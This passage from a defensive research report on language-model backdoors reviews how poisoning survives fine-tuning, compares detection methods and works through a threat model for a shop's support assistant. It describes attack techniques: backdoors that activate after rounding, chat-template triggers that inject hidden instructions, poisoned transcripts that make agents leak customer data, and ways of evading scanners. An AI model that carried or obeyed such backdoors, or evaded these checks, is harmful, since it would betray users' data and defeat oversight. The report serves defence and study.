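| Medical questions | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Code | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics | 14.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

For each of the three specialised datasets, the attack was weakest when the victim trained on the same dataset as the attacker. Full knowledge of the data is therefore not always the best case for the attacker, so testing only that case may not give an upper limit on the attack's strength.

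### Testing what the threat model assumes

If the attacker in a threat model doesn't know the victim's settings, the experiment has to vary them. Gloaguen and colleagues varied them while keeping the model and payload the same, repeating each run five times. The victim normally trained all the weights for 2,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00005 that fell steadily from the start.

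| Victim's settings | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Learning rate rises, then falls in a straight line | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
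| Learning rate rises, then falls in a curve | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |

In the table published by Gloaguen and colleagues, only three of the nine changes left the rate above 10 per cent on any dataset. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the attack works in "most realistic finetuning configurations". A few per cent might still satisfy an advertiser, since untouched models mentioned the brand in fewer than 0.3 per cent of answers, but readers can judge that only because the researchers published the failures.

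LoRA had opposite effects in the two studies. It preserved Zhao and colleagues' backdoors, probably because it left most of the poisoned weights unchanged, but it nearly stopped the other study's attack, which depends on fine-tuning changing the model. Results for LoRA may not hold for full fine-tuning, or the reverse, so a study has to test both if its threat model doesn't specify which the victim will use.

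The experiment should also change the victim's dataset, not just draw different examples from the same collection. Kurita and colleagues would have missed their IMDb result if they had tried only Yelp and Amazon. In a more demanding test, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisons a model on retail tasks, fine-tunes it on clean airline tasks and varies the amount of clean training. The attacker's tuning should use data kept apart from the final test, as Zhan and colleagues' did. Otherwise the researchers may give the attacker information it would not have under the threat model.

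Each run also needs a clean model given the same fine-tuning, because harmless training can cause bad behaviour on its own. In another of Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, a clean 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 4.4 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning on code and 42.7 per cent afterwards. The attacked model reached 89.9 per cent, so only about half of that figure can be attributed to the attack.

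With such results, an author can replace "the attacker does not know the victim's hyperparameters" with a statement that readers can check. For Kurita and colleagues' full method, it might say that the attacker has reviews from another website and doesn't know the learning rate, and that the trigger works every time if the victim fine-tunes at a learning rate of 0.00002 with batches of 32, but 50 to 56 per cent of the time at 0.00005 with batches of 8.

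## Choosing checks that fit the attacker

A threat model also helps a defender decide which checks are worth running. Each check requires certain materials, such as the model files, a trusted original, the training data or a record of the training, and the attacker's position determines which of these the defender has. Most companies start with a held-out test, which runs the model on examples that were not in its training data.

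### Testing on random inputs

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one input per million, and a company tests the model on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs. Each input has a 0.999999 chance of lacking the trigger, so the chance that all of them lack it is

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$$

If one input in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 random inputs will miss it about 99 per cent of the time. The company would need to test about 3 million inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. A service that handles a million messages a day would receive it about once a day.

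The chance of finding the backdoor is even lower, because the payload may fail to appear, and a tester who sees it once may take it for an ordinary mistake. If the attacker invented the trigger, it may never occur in ordinary inputs, and then no number of random tests will find it.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive later, which isn't true for the date trigger that Pallakonda and colleagues used. A tester can cover some of these cases with little effort by deliberately varying the date, the input length and other conditions.

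Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves safely, did not distinguish Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models from models trained only on clean examples. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, was more useful. At a temperature of 1.2, their smaller poisoned model issued the malicious command on about 1.3 per cent of requests without the trigger. At that rate, a tester who sent 300 such requests would see the command at least once about 98 per cent of the time.

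An attacker can reduce this leakage with further training that withholds the reward whenever the model produces the malicious command without its trigger. Such training cut the rate to about 0.7 per cent, at which 300 requests would bring out the command at least once about 86 per cent of the time. The tester also needs a way to recognise a malicious command among legitimate ones.

### Hashes and signatures

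A hash, the checksum described earlier, shows whether two files are identical. A digital signature also shows who signed the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model-signing project that covers all the files in a release. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties a signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a public log.

Hashes and signatures work well against a re-publisher who passes off an altered copy as the original. The downloader has to get the hash or signature from the real owner because, as Tanveer notes, a hash that comes with a malicious file does not show that the model is harmless. The check also has to cover the tokenizer and chat template, since an attacker can put a backdoor there without changing the weights. Someone who has taken over the owner's publishing account could replace both the file and its listed hash,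 but could not forge the signature without also controlling the signing identity.

A copy with rounded weights never matches the original, so the insurer in the earlier example would have to download the laboratory's original weights, check them and round them itself.

Signatures offer no protection against the owner, who can validly sign a backdoored model. The signature is also valid when an honest owner signs a model that an employee or data donor has already backdoored.

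### Comparing weights

A defender who has the original can also subtract its weights from the copy's. Tanveer's comparison measures how much each row of a weight table changed and flags rows that changed far more than the rest. It flagged both tables altered by the tiny edit to Phi-2, and one row's change was 226 standard deviations above the average. The model's predictions on the eight test prompts had barely changed, so comparing weights was much more sensitive than that test of behaviour.

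The comparison is less useful when the publisher says it fine-tuned the model, because harmless fine-tunes are flagged too. In Tanveer's test on a Llama model, the largest score was 14.6 after training on poisoned examples and 14.1 after training on harmless ones.

A more specific measurement can separate poisoned from harmless fine-tunes, but it may not carry over to other models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a weight statistic that separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones on a 1.5-billion-weight model. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its score fell to 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The cut-off also depended on the adapter's rank, and one chosen at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

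The same study had more success testing behaviour. It put a set of short phrases in front of malicious inputs and measured how often each phrase made the filter let them through. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. The same cut-off worked on a larger model and on one from another family. But a longer trigger made of common words evaded the part of the test that looks for a single unusual phrase, so a fixed list of phrases may not be enough.

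Khilar searches the weight difference for signs of the trigger, without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. Khilar fixed the rule before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been adjusted afterwards. The method failed against an attacker who trained the model to evade it. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the weights, but a defender would not know which place to trust.

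### Recovering the trigger by running the model

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the model files but no reference copy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it write freely under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.

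The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text and tries pieces of them as triggers on ordinary prompts. It scores a piece higher if the model becomes more certain of its next words, if its answer moves away from the normal one, and if the model makes little use of the piece when processing the rest of the prompt. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

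The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the researchers had fine-tuned most of them in several different ways. However, all 41 had the same trigger and reply, so this is better evidence that the scanner works on different models than that it works on different backdoors.

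Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13. A hub that scanned 1.8 million models with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have about 18,000 false alarms to investigate.

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. In one of them, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original. To classify these models, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared how often the code contained vulnerabilities with and without each candidate trigger. The search required no knowledge of the payload, but this comparison depended on knowing what kind of harm to measure.

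Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss some kinds of trigger and should be one part of a wider defence. Other researchers have since tested its central assumption in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), using a backdoor triggered by a topic discussed in a certain tone rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner will struggle with such triggers.

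Tanveer tried a similar method on a model fine-tuned with poisoned examples and on one with directly edited weights. The fine-tuned model produced its payload in 31 of 39 texts but never its trigger, and the edited model produced neither. An attacker who edits the weights directly may not use any poisoned examples for the model to memorise, so the method is better suited to finding backdoors planted by data donors or by attackers who fine-tune. It also can't recover a trigger phrase when the trigger is the length of the text, as in the backdoor Wen and colleagues used.

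### A scanner that cleared no models

Tanveer's own scanner, published in November 2026, can also work without a reference copy. It inserts rare and special tokens into conversations and checks the replies for tool requests, such as a request to run a program, without carrying them out. It labels the model "backdoored" if this test produces a serious finding, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, such as unusual internal activity, and "clean" if there is neither.

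| Actual state | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's "backdoored" label is useful because no clean model received it. Every clean model received the "suspicious" label, as did the backdoored model that the scanner missed, so that label doesn't help separate the two. Rare tokens often make harmless models behave oddly, and the scanner can't distinguish this from a sign of tampering.

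Tanveer had also adjusted the rule using some of the same models, and some of the backdoored ones were related to each other, so four out of five is not an estimate of how many backdoors the scanner would catch on a public hub. The scanner may still be a reasonable way to choose which models an expert should examine first, since a scan took between 7 and 146 seconds.

### Watching the model at work

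Some defenders examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, studied models of 1 and 8 billion weights with a backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate activations into individual features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

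The researchers already had triggered prompts to study. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that defenders rarely have such prompts, so methods that need them are unrealistic for checking an unknown model. A probe could be more useful on live traffic, where the attacker, or a user by accident, supplies the trigger. The defender would still have to decide which activations count as abnormal.

When the payload is an action, a defender can check the action without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call, and if the rating is critical, a language model checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the version they recommend caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones, compared with 16.35 per cent for the classifier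 alone. It added about half a second per call on average.

Every malicious call in that test used the same command, so the monitor might miss other commands. It also can't catch a payload that consists only of words, such as a false verdict on a fraudulent e-mail. But it doesn't need the model files, so a company that rents a model and runs the tools on its own machines can check the calls even if it distrusts the host.

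### Filtering data and recording its source

A trainer can defend against a data donor by filtering the data before training and recording where each document came from. The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, so the trainer should judge a filter by how many poisoned examples it lets through, not by the percentage it removes.

A poisoned dataset can pass a filter if each example looks ordinary on its own, so passing is only weak evidence that the data is safe.

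A provenance record lists the source, the date of collection and a hash for each document. If an attacker later buys a lapsed domain and replaces its content, the new file won't match the hash, and a trainer who downloads it can throw it away. The hash does not help if the content was already malicious when somebody recorded it. If the trainer later discovers malicious content, they can still use the record to find everything else from the same source and work out which models to retrain. The record can also help against an insider, as long as the insider can't edit it.

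### Auditing a provider's training

A client can't filter data that a provider adds after receiving the dataset. Jin and colleagues' spot-checking scheme, AFTune, lets the client check the training itself. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers of the network over a few consecutive steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client their hashes, so the provider can't alter the saved numbers later without the client noticing.

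The client then chooses some blocks. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider's own software can't tamper with, repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results. The provider's weights stay private. If the client checks a share $\pi$ of the blocks and the provider tampered with $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

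$$1 - (1 - \pi)^{k}$$

Which blocks the client checks matters as much as how many it checks. Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider that replaces 10 per cent of 2,048 training examples for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Checking a fifth of all blocks at random gave a 35.9 per cent chance. Checking a tenth, chosen only from the blocks where the data enters the network, gave 97.8 per cent. Those blocks make up an eighth of the total in this set-up, so checking a tenth appears to cover most of them.

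These figures assume that the provider packs its poisoned examples into as few steps as possible to escape the audit. This could weaken the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples were less effective when many of them shared a batch. But a backdoor that needs only 90 examples could fit into a single block, and a client who checked a tenth of the input blocks would then miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The client could instead check all 16 blocks in a set of 2,048 examples, which would take roughly 13 minutes at about 48 seconds each, plus the time to prepare them.

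Direct changes to the weights are harder to catch because they can occur in any block. Checking the whole run would take about 1.7 hours at the same speed, though several machines could share the work.

The provider also has to do extra work during training.

| Model | Extra training time | Storage for 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
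| Qwen3-14B | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |

Larger blocks reduce training time and storage but take longer to check. If storage grows in proportion to the data, 100,000 examples on the Llama model would need more than 6 terabytes. The client would probably have to pay for this, so it has to decide whether the model is important enough to justify the expense.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust special hardware. But Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-weight model, which is too slow for most services.

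AFTune can check hosting as well as training, so it can expose a host that swaps the model or rewrites replies. The check is reliable only if the host runs the model at a higher numerical precision than many services use. At the common lower precision, normal rounding differences between machines were large enough to hide some deliberate changes.

A model can pass an honest audit and still contain a backdoor. The audit confirms that the provider used the agreed data, but a malicious donor may already have added poisoned examples to that data. The provider may also have hidden a backdoor in the base model or in the random numbers used for training.

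### Removing a backdoor

A defender might try to remove a suspected backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data, which can be done without knowing the trigger. But this may only weaken the backdoor, as it did in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues studied, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure what remains.

More targeted methods often assume that the defender does know it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets out what a successful removal would achieve. Let $\theta$ be the backdoored model, $\theta'$ the repaired one, $x$ an ordinary prompt and $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger. Then the probabilities that the models give to possible answers should satisfy

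$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the old model would have without the trigger, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. The defender can test the first condition only with a known trigger, so this kind of repair has to come after a search has found one.

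A model may pass that test with the known trigger and still contain a backdoor. Abad and colleagues repaired backdoored image classifiers with three methods, including fine-tuning. To look for what remained, they compared the classifiers' average activations on clean images and on images with the original trigger. The difference gave them a direction that represented the backdoor. They then searched for small image changes that pushed activations in that direction and produced the attacker's label. These changes still worked in most cases after the repairs had disabled the original trigger.

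A high success rate alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because small, carefully calculated changes can fool clean image classifiers too. Abad and colleagues respond that their changes follow the same internal direction as the original trigger. They also found that a standard attack, which ignores this direction, could end up in the same region of the network. This supports their explanation, but it also makes the remaining backdoor harder to separate from the classifier's ordinary weaknesses.

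A backdoor in a language model can respond to more than its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. After a repair, a defender should therefore test altered and partial triggers as well as the original.

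Replacing the model is often safer than repairing it. A company that downloaded a bad re-upload can go back to the owner's original, and a client can have another provider repeat the fine-tuning. A trainer who finds poisoned documents can remove them and retrain, perhaps from a checkpoint saved before training reached them, although repeating a large pre-training run may cost too much. If the owner planted the backdoor, the customer needs a different model.

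### Which checks fit which attackers

The table assumes the person running the check is the owner's customer, the insider's honest colleague, the provider's client, the re-publisher's downloader or the trainer who uses a donor's data. "Works" means the check should expose the attack, or be very likely to, if the defender has what the check requires. "Partly" means it catches or weakens only some versions of the attack. "Cannot" means the defender lacks the access it needs or the attack leaves nothing for the check to find. The entry for audited training by an insider's colleagues is a judgement, because Jin and colleagues tested their system only for a provider's clients.

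| Check | Owner | Insider | Provider that trains | Provider that hosts | Re-publisher | Data donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out tests | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Hash or signature | Cannot | Partly, for changes after signing | Cannot | Cannot | Works, with an authentic original | Cannot |
| Weight comparison | Cannot | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Works if the copy should be identical, otherwise partly | Partly, for fine-tuning data |
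| Trigger search | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Partly | Partly |
| Activation probes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Partly | Partly |
| Monitoring tool calls | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Data filtering and provenance | Cannot | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Partly |
| Audited training and hosting | Cannot | Partly | Works, if the client checks enough blocks | Works, if the client checks enough replies | Cannot | Cannot |
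| Cleaning by fine-tuning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Partly | Partly |

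## A worked threat model for one company's model

A hypothetical online shop wants an assistant to answer its customers. It downloads a compressed copy of an open-weight chat model, which a volunteer made by rounding each weight to about four bits and published as a GGUF file. The shop pays a provider to fine-tune this copy on 20,000 transcripts of past support conversations, 300 of which came from an outside contractor. Another company hosts the finished model at an endpoint, an internet address to which the shop's website sends each customer's message. The assistant can read and update records of customers' complaints through a ticketing tool.

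Providers normally fine-tune full-precision weights, so the threat model also has to state how this provider handles the rounded ones. The provider expands them into a longer number format, trains them and rounds the result again. The expansion neither restores the digits the volunteer discarded nor removes anything the volunteer added. The provider also keeps the chat template from the volunteer's file.

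### The parties

A community-made copy involves at least two parties, the volunteer who rounded the weights and whoever published them at full precision. The publisher could have been the laboratory or a stranger who had altered the laboratory's release. The table applies the earlier sections' general lists of powers and knowledge to everyone who could have affected the shop's assistant.

| Party | Goal | What they can change | What they know | Who supplies the trigger |
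|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the full-precision weights | Make compressed copies promote a product | All weights, before rounding | Common rounding methods, but nothing about the shop | The volunteer, by rounding the model |
| Volunteer | Steal from or mislead whoever adopts the copy | Weights, tokenizer and chat template | The released model, but not the transcripts or training settings | Customers who happen to use a common phrase |
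| Contractor | Read other customers' tickets | 300 transcripts, including the tool calls in them | The transcript format and the tool's commands, but not the training settings | The contractor, posing as a customer |
| Customers | Get refunds they aren't owed | Their own messages in old transcripts and new chats | How support staff usually reply | The same customers |
| Fine-tuning provider | Keep access to ticket data after the job ends | Training data, settings and final weights | All 20,000 transcripts and every setting | An employee or accomplice posing as a customer |
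| Host | Read or alter conversations | Every reply and tool call, and which model answers | The finished model and all live messages | Nobody, since ordinary software can pick out conversations |
| Shop's own staff | Fraud or sabotage | All the transcripts and the choice of model | The data, the tool and the shop's tests | An employee posing as a customer |

Li, Liu and colleagues consider whether the attacker knows the victim's defences, in addition to the task data and the training settings. The shop's staff know the defences. The provider does too if the shop sends it the acceptance test in advance, so the shop should keep that test to itself.

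### The nearest evidence for each entry

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built models that misbehave only after somebody else compresses them by rounding their weights. They first trained a model to misbehave. Rounding turns a range of nearby values into the same number, so they could then change most weights slightly without changing the rounded result. They estimated a safe range for each of these weights, froze the others, and trained the model to behave well again within those ranges. The full-precision model then looked normal, but rounding it largely restored the bad behaviour.

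The attack worked on three models and nine common GGUF formats. Compressed versions showed the planted behaviour more often than full-precision versions, by up to 88.7 percentage points for insecure code and 85.0 for promoted content. The attacker has to know which rounding methods people use but doesn't carry out the rounding. However, users in this threat model run the compressed copy unchanged, while the shop's provider trains it and rounds it again, which might weaken the behaviour. The shop also receives an already rounded copy, so unless the attacker adds a second trigger, the behaviour should appear in ordinary answers, where the shop's tests could find it.

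The volunteer has an easier method, which is to change only the chat template in a GGUF file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, and *BadTemplate* also used it. When a user's message contained a chosen everyday phrase, the template added a hidden instruction that cut average accuracy on factual questions from about 90 to 15 per cent. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the same text as the original template. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

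Fogel and colleagues then tested agents on the AgentDojo benchmark. The hidden instruction made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 61 per cent of triggered runs with Mistral-8B, 69 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B. In many of the runs where the attack failed, Qwen3-8B focused on the user's request or ran out of space while reasoning, so the researchers don't regard its lower rate as a safety feature.

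This evidence applies quite directly to the shop, because fine-tuning the weights doesn't change the template. But each AgentDojo test paired the attacker's task with tools that could perform it, and the volunteer doesn't know which tools the shop will connect, so a general instruction might work less often.

The volunteer could put the backdoor in the weights instead. *Malice in Agentland* tests this with customer-service agents, whose backdoor made them send a customer's details to an outside server. The attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. But only 70 of those examples came from the new customer-service task, and the rest showed general tool use. The attacker had also poisoned half of the original training data. The shop has four times as many examples, all from its own work, so its fine-tuning might remove more of the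 backdoor.

Customers could have put a trigger phrase in old transcripts, but the shop's staff wrote the replies. A customer would have to persuade staff repeatedly to do something harmful for the model to learn it. The risk is greater if an AI system wrote the replies. In another experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, a compromised tool returned hidden instructions to a model that was generating training conversations. The model followed them, which poisoned 200 of the 4,000 conversations it generated. A second model trained on these conversations followed the same instructions in every test, up from 17 per cent before this training.

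The provider can poison as many transcripts as it likes. With 200 poisoned examples in the same customer-service setting, the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on models with 7 to 32 billion weights and 47 per cent of the time on a model with 3 billion. These results carry over fairly well to the shop's case because a provider could repeat the experiment on the shop's data until it worked.

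The closest source on the host is the list of possible attacks by Jin and colleagues, and a host could almost certainly edit replies. The closest reported case to a backdoor planted by staff is the intern's alleged sabotage, which involved no trigger. The poisoning experiments still show what an employee with access to the transcripts could achieve.

### The contractor's 300 transcripts

The contractor supplied 300 of the 20,000 transcripts, or 1.5 per cent. In the customer-service experiments, 40 poisoned examples among 4,000 had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 gave 97 per cent.

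What this result implies for the shop depends on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. If the share matters more, the attack would probably fail, because the contractor's 1.5 per cent corresponds to 60 examples in the experiment. Matching the successful share of 2.5 per cent would take 500 transcripts. If the number matters more, the contractor has three times as many examples as the successful attack needed. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered far more, so the shop shouldn't treat 1.5 per cent as too small to worry about.

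They also found that 50 to 90 poisoned examples could make GPT-3.5 switch to German more than 80 per cent of the time, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The shop's 20,000 transcripts fall within that range, and 90 poisoned examples would be less than a third of the contractor's batch.

This is a warning for the shop, but the shop's model may behave differently. GPT-3.5 had written the German answers, which probably made them easy to learn. The contractor needs the assistant to issue a particular tool call at the right moment, which took at least 750 examples in *SilentCall*. The provider's learning rate and the order of the transcripts would also affect how many examples the contractor needs.

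The 80 per cent threshold could also make the shop too confident, because a contractor who can open new chats doesn't need a reliable backdoor. One that works 10 per cent of the time has about an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The shop could replace some of this guesswork with an experiment. It could plant a harmless backdoor in 90 transcripts and then in 300, have the provider train a test copy each time, and measure how often the trigger works. This would require two extra training runs.

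Reading the contractor's batch takes less work. If 100 of the 300 transcripts are poisoned, ten chosen at random from the batch will include at least one about 98 per cent of the time, while ten chosen from all 20,000 will include one about 5 per cent of the time. The reader still has to recognise a poisoned transcript. In *Malice in Agentland*, four automated screening models caught between 0 and 7.8 per cent of the poisoned customer-service examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8 per cent of clean examples, largely because support conversations contain addresses and card details.

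### Ranking the entries

The ranking below assumes the shop runs an ordinary held-out test and reads a few transcripts from the whole collection. Ease of access means how easily an attacker could get into the position.

| Rank | Party | Ease of access | Likely harm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volunteer | Easy | High | Low |
| 2 | Contractor | Moderate | High | Low |
| 3 | Host | Difficult | Very high | Very low |
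| 4 | Fine-tuning provider | Difficult | High | Low |
| 5 | Shop's own staff | Difficult | High | Moderate |
| 6 | Publisher of the full-precision weights | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 7 | Customers | Easy | Low | Moderate |

These are judgements based mostly on ease of access. Almost anyone can upload a compressed model under a false name, and the template attack needs no training. The contractor comes next because the 300 transcripts show exactly how the ticketing tool works, but the shop knows who supplied them and the attack may fail.

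The host could do the most damage, since it handles every conversation. But it has a contract and a business to lose, and few people could get into its position. A hospital or a bank might reasonably rank the host as the top threat, because one successful attack would do the hospital or bank much more harm.

Employees rank below the provider because their colleagues work with the same files and may notice changes. The publisher of the full-precision weights can't target the shop specifically and needs the volunteer to choose that version. Customers have the easiest access, but they control only half of what the model would have to learn.

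### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the shop downloads the laboratory's official release, checks its signature and rounds the weights itself. This removes the stranger who might have altered the full-precision weights from the threat model. It also removes the volunteer, provided the shop takes the tokenizer and template from the laboratory too. The laboratory and its insiders remain, and they could still have prepared weights that misbehave after rounding. The other five entries don't change.

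If the shop keeps the community copy but fine-tunes it in-house, the provider is no longer a threat. Staff become a larger one, because they now control the learning rate, the training objective and the final weights. The shop also takes on the risk of tampered training software. The contractor's transcripts are just as dangerous as before, though the shop can now shuffle them and train a comparison model without them.

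Removing the ticketing tool instead eliminates the contractor's and customers' entries as written, since the assistant can no longer read tickets or approve refunds. The contractor could still try to make it give bad advice, so the threat model would need a new entry with a less harmful payload. The volunteer can do more. Fogel and colleagues made models without tools add an attacker's link to their answers in about 90 per cent of triggered cases on average. The host can still read everything that customers type.

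### Faults to look for in any threat model

Some studies describe a "weight-only" attacker but give that attacker the victim's data. An experiment about the volunteer would have this fault if it planted the backdoor using the shop's transcripts. Readers have to trace where each example in the attack came from to find the fault. Even when researchers disclose the overlap, it can be hard to interpret. In its web-browsing test, *Malice in Agentland* planted a backdoor using one data collection and then fine-tuned the model on a clean version of the same collection. The backdoor survived this fine-tuning, which the researchers regard as a strong defence. But Cui and colleagues found that overlap between the attacker's and victim's data can protect a backdoor, so the result may not hold for a victim with different data.

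A study may also test its backdoor only on the model the attacker released, although the victim will fine-tune it. The shop's model should be tested after both its training and its second rounding. The test should also cover an attacker who plants several backdoors. In tests by Huang and colleagues, defensive fine-tuning erased about 56 per cent of single backdoors but only 36 per cent of those planted in groups of two to four. The test should check for any unexpected tool call, since a surviving trigger may set off a different payload.

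A threat model should describe the whole route of an attack, from the trigger to the place where the attacker reads the data. In the customer-service experiments, the trigger was text in a customer's record, which the agent read through a tool. A contractor who can't edit the shop's customer records would need a trigger that works in a chat message. The payload also has to be possible with the tools the assistant has. The agents in the experiments had a tool that could send data to any web address, while the shop's tool only handles tickets. The contractor might get around this by having the assistant copy another customer's details into the contractor's own ticket.

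"Provider" often needs replacing with a more specific term, because it could mean the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, a dishonest employee at either, or an outsider who tampered with their software. In the shop's case, Jin and colleagues' audit of the training would not cover the hosting company, and if it started from the hash of the volunteer's file, it would miss any backdoor already in that file.

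A defence may need a reference copy that the victim doesn't have. If the provider returns the fine-tuned weights, the shop can compare them with the volunteer's copy, but a backdoor that the volunteer planted could be in both files. The shop could download the laboratory's original weights and compare the volunteer's copy with those, but then it would have little reason to keep using the copy. One defence tested in *Malice in Agentland* needs the base weights and a set of normal examples to establish a baseline for ordinary behaviour. It flagged every attack, but also 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks, because most of the normal examples came from a different kind of conversation.
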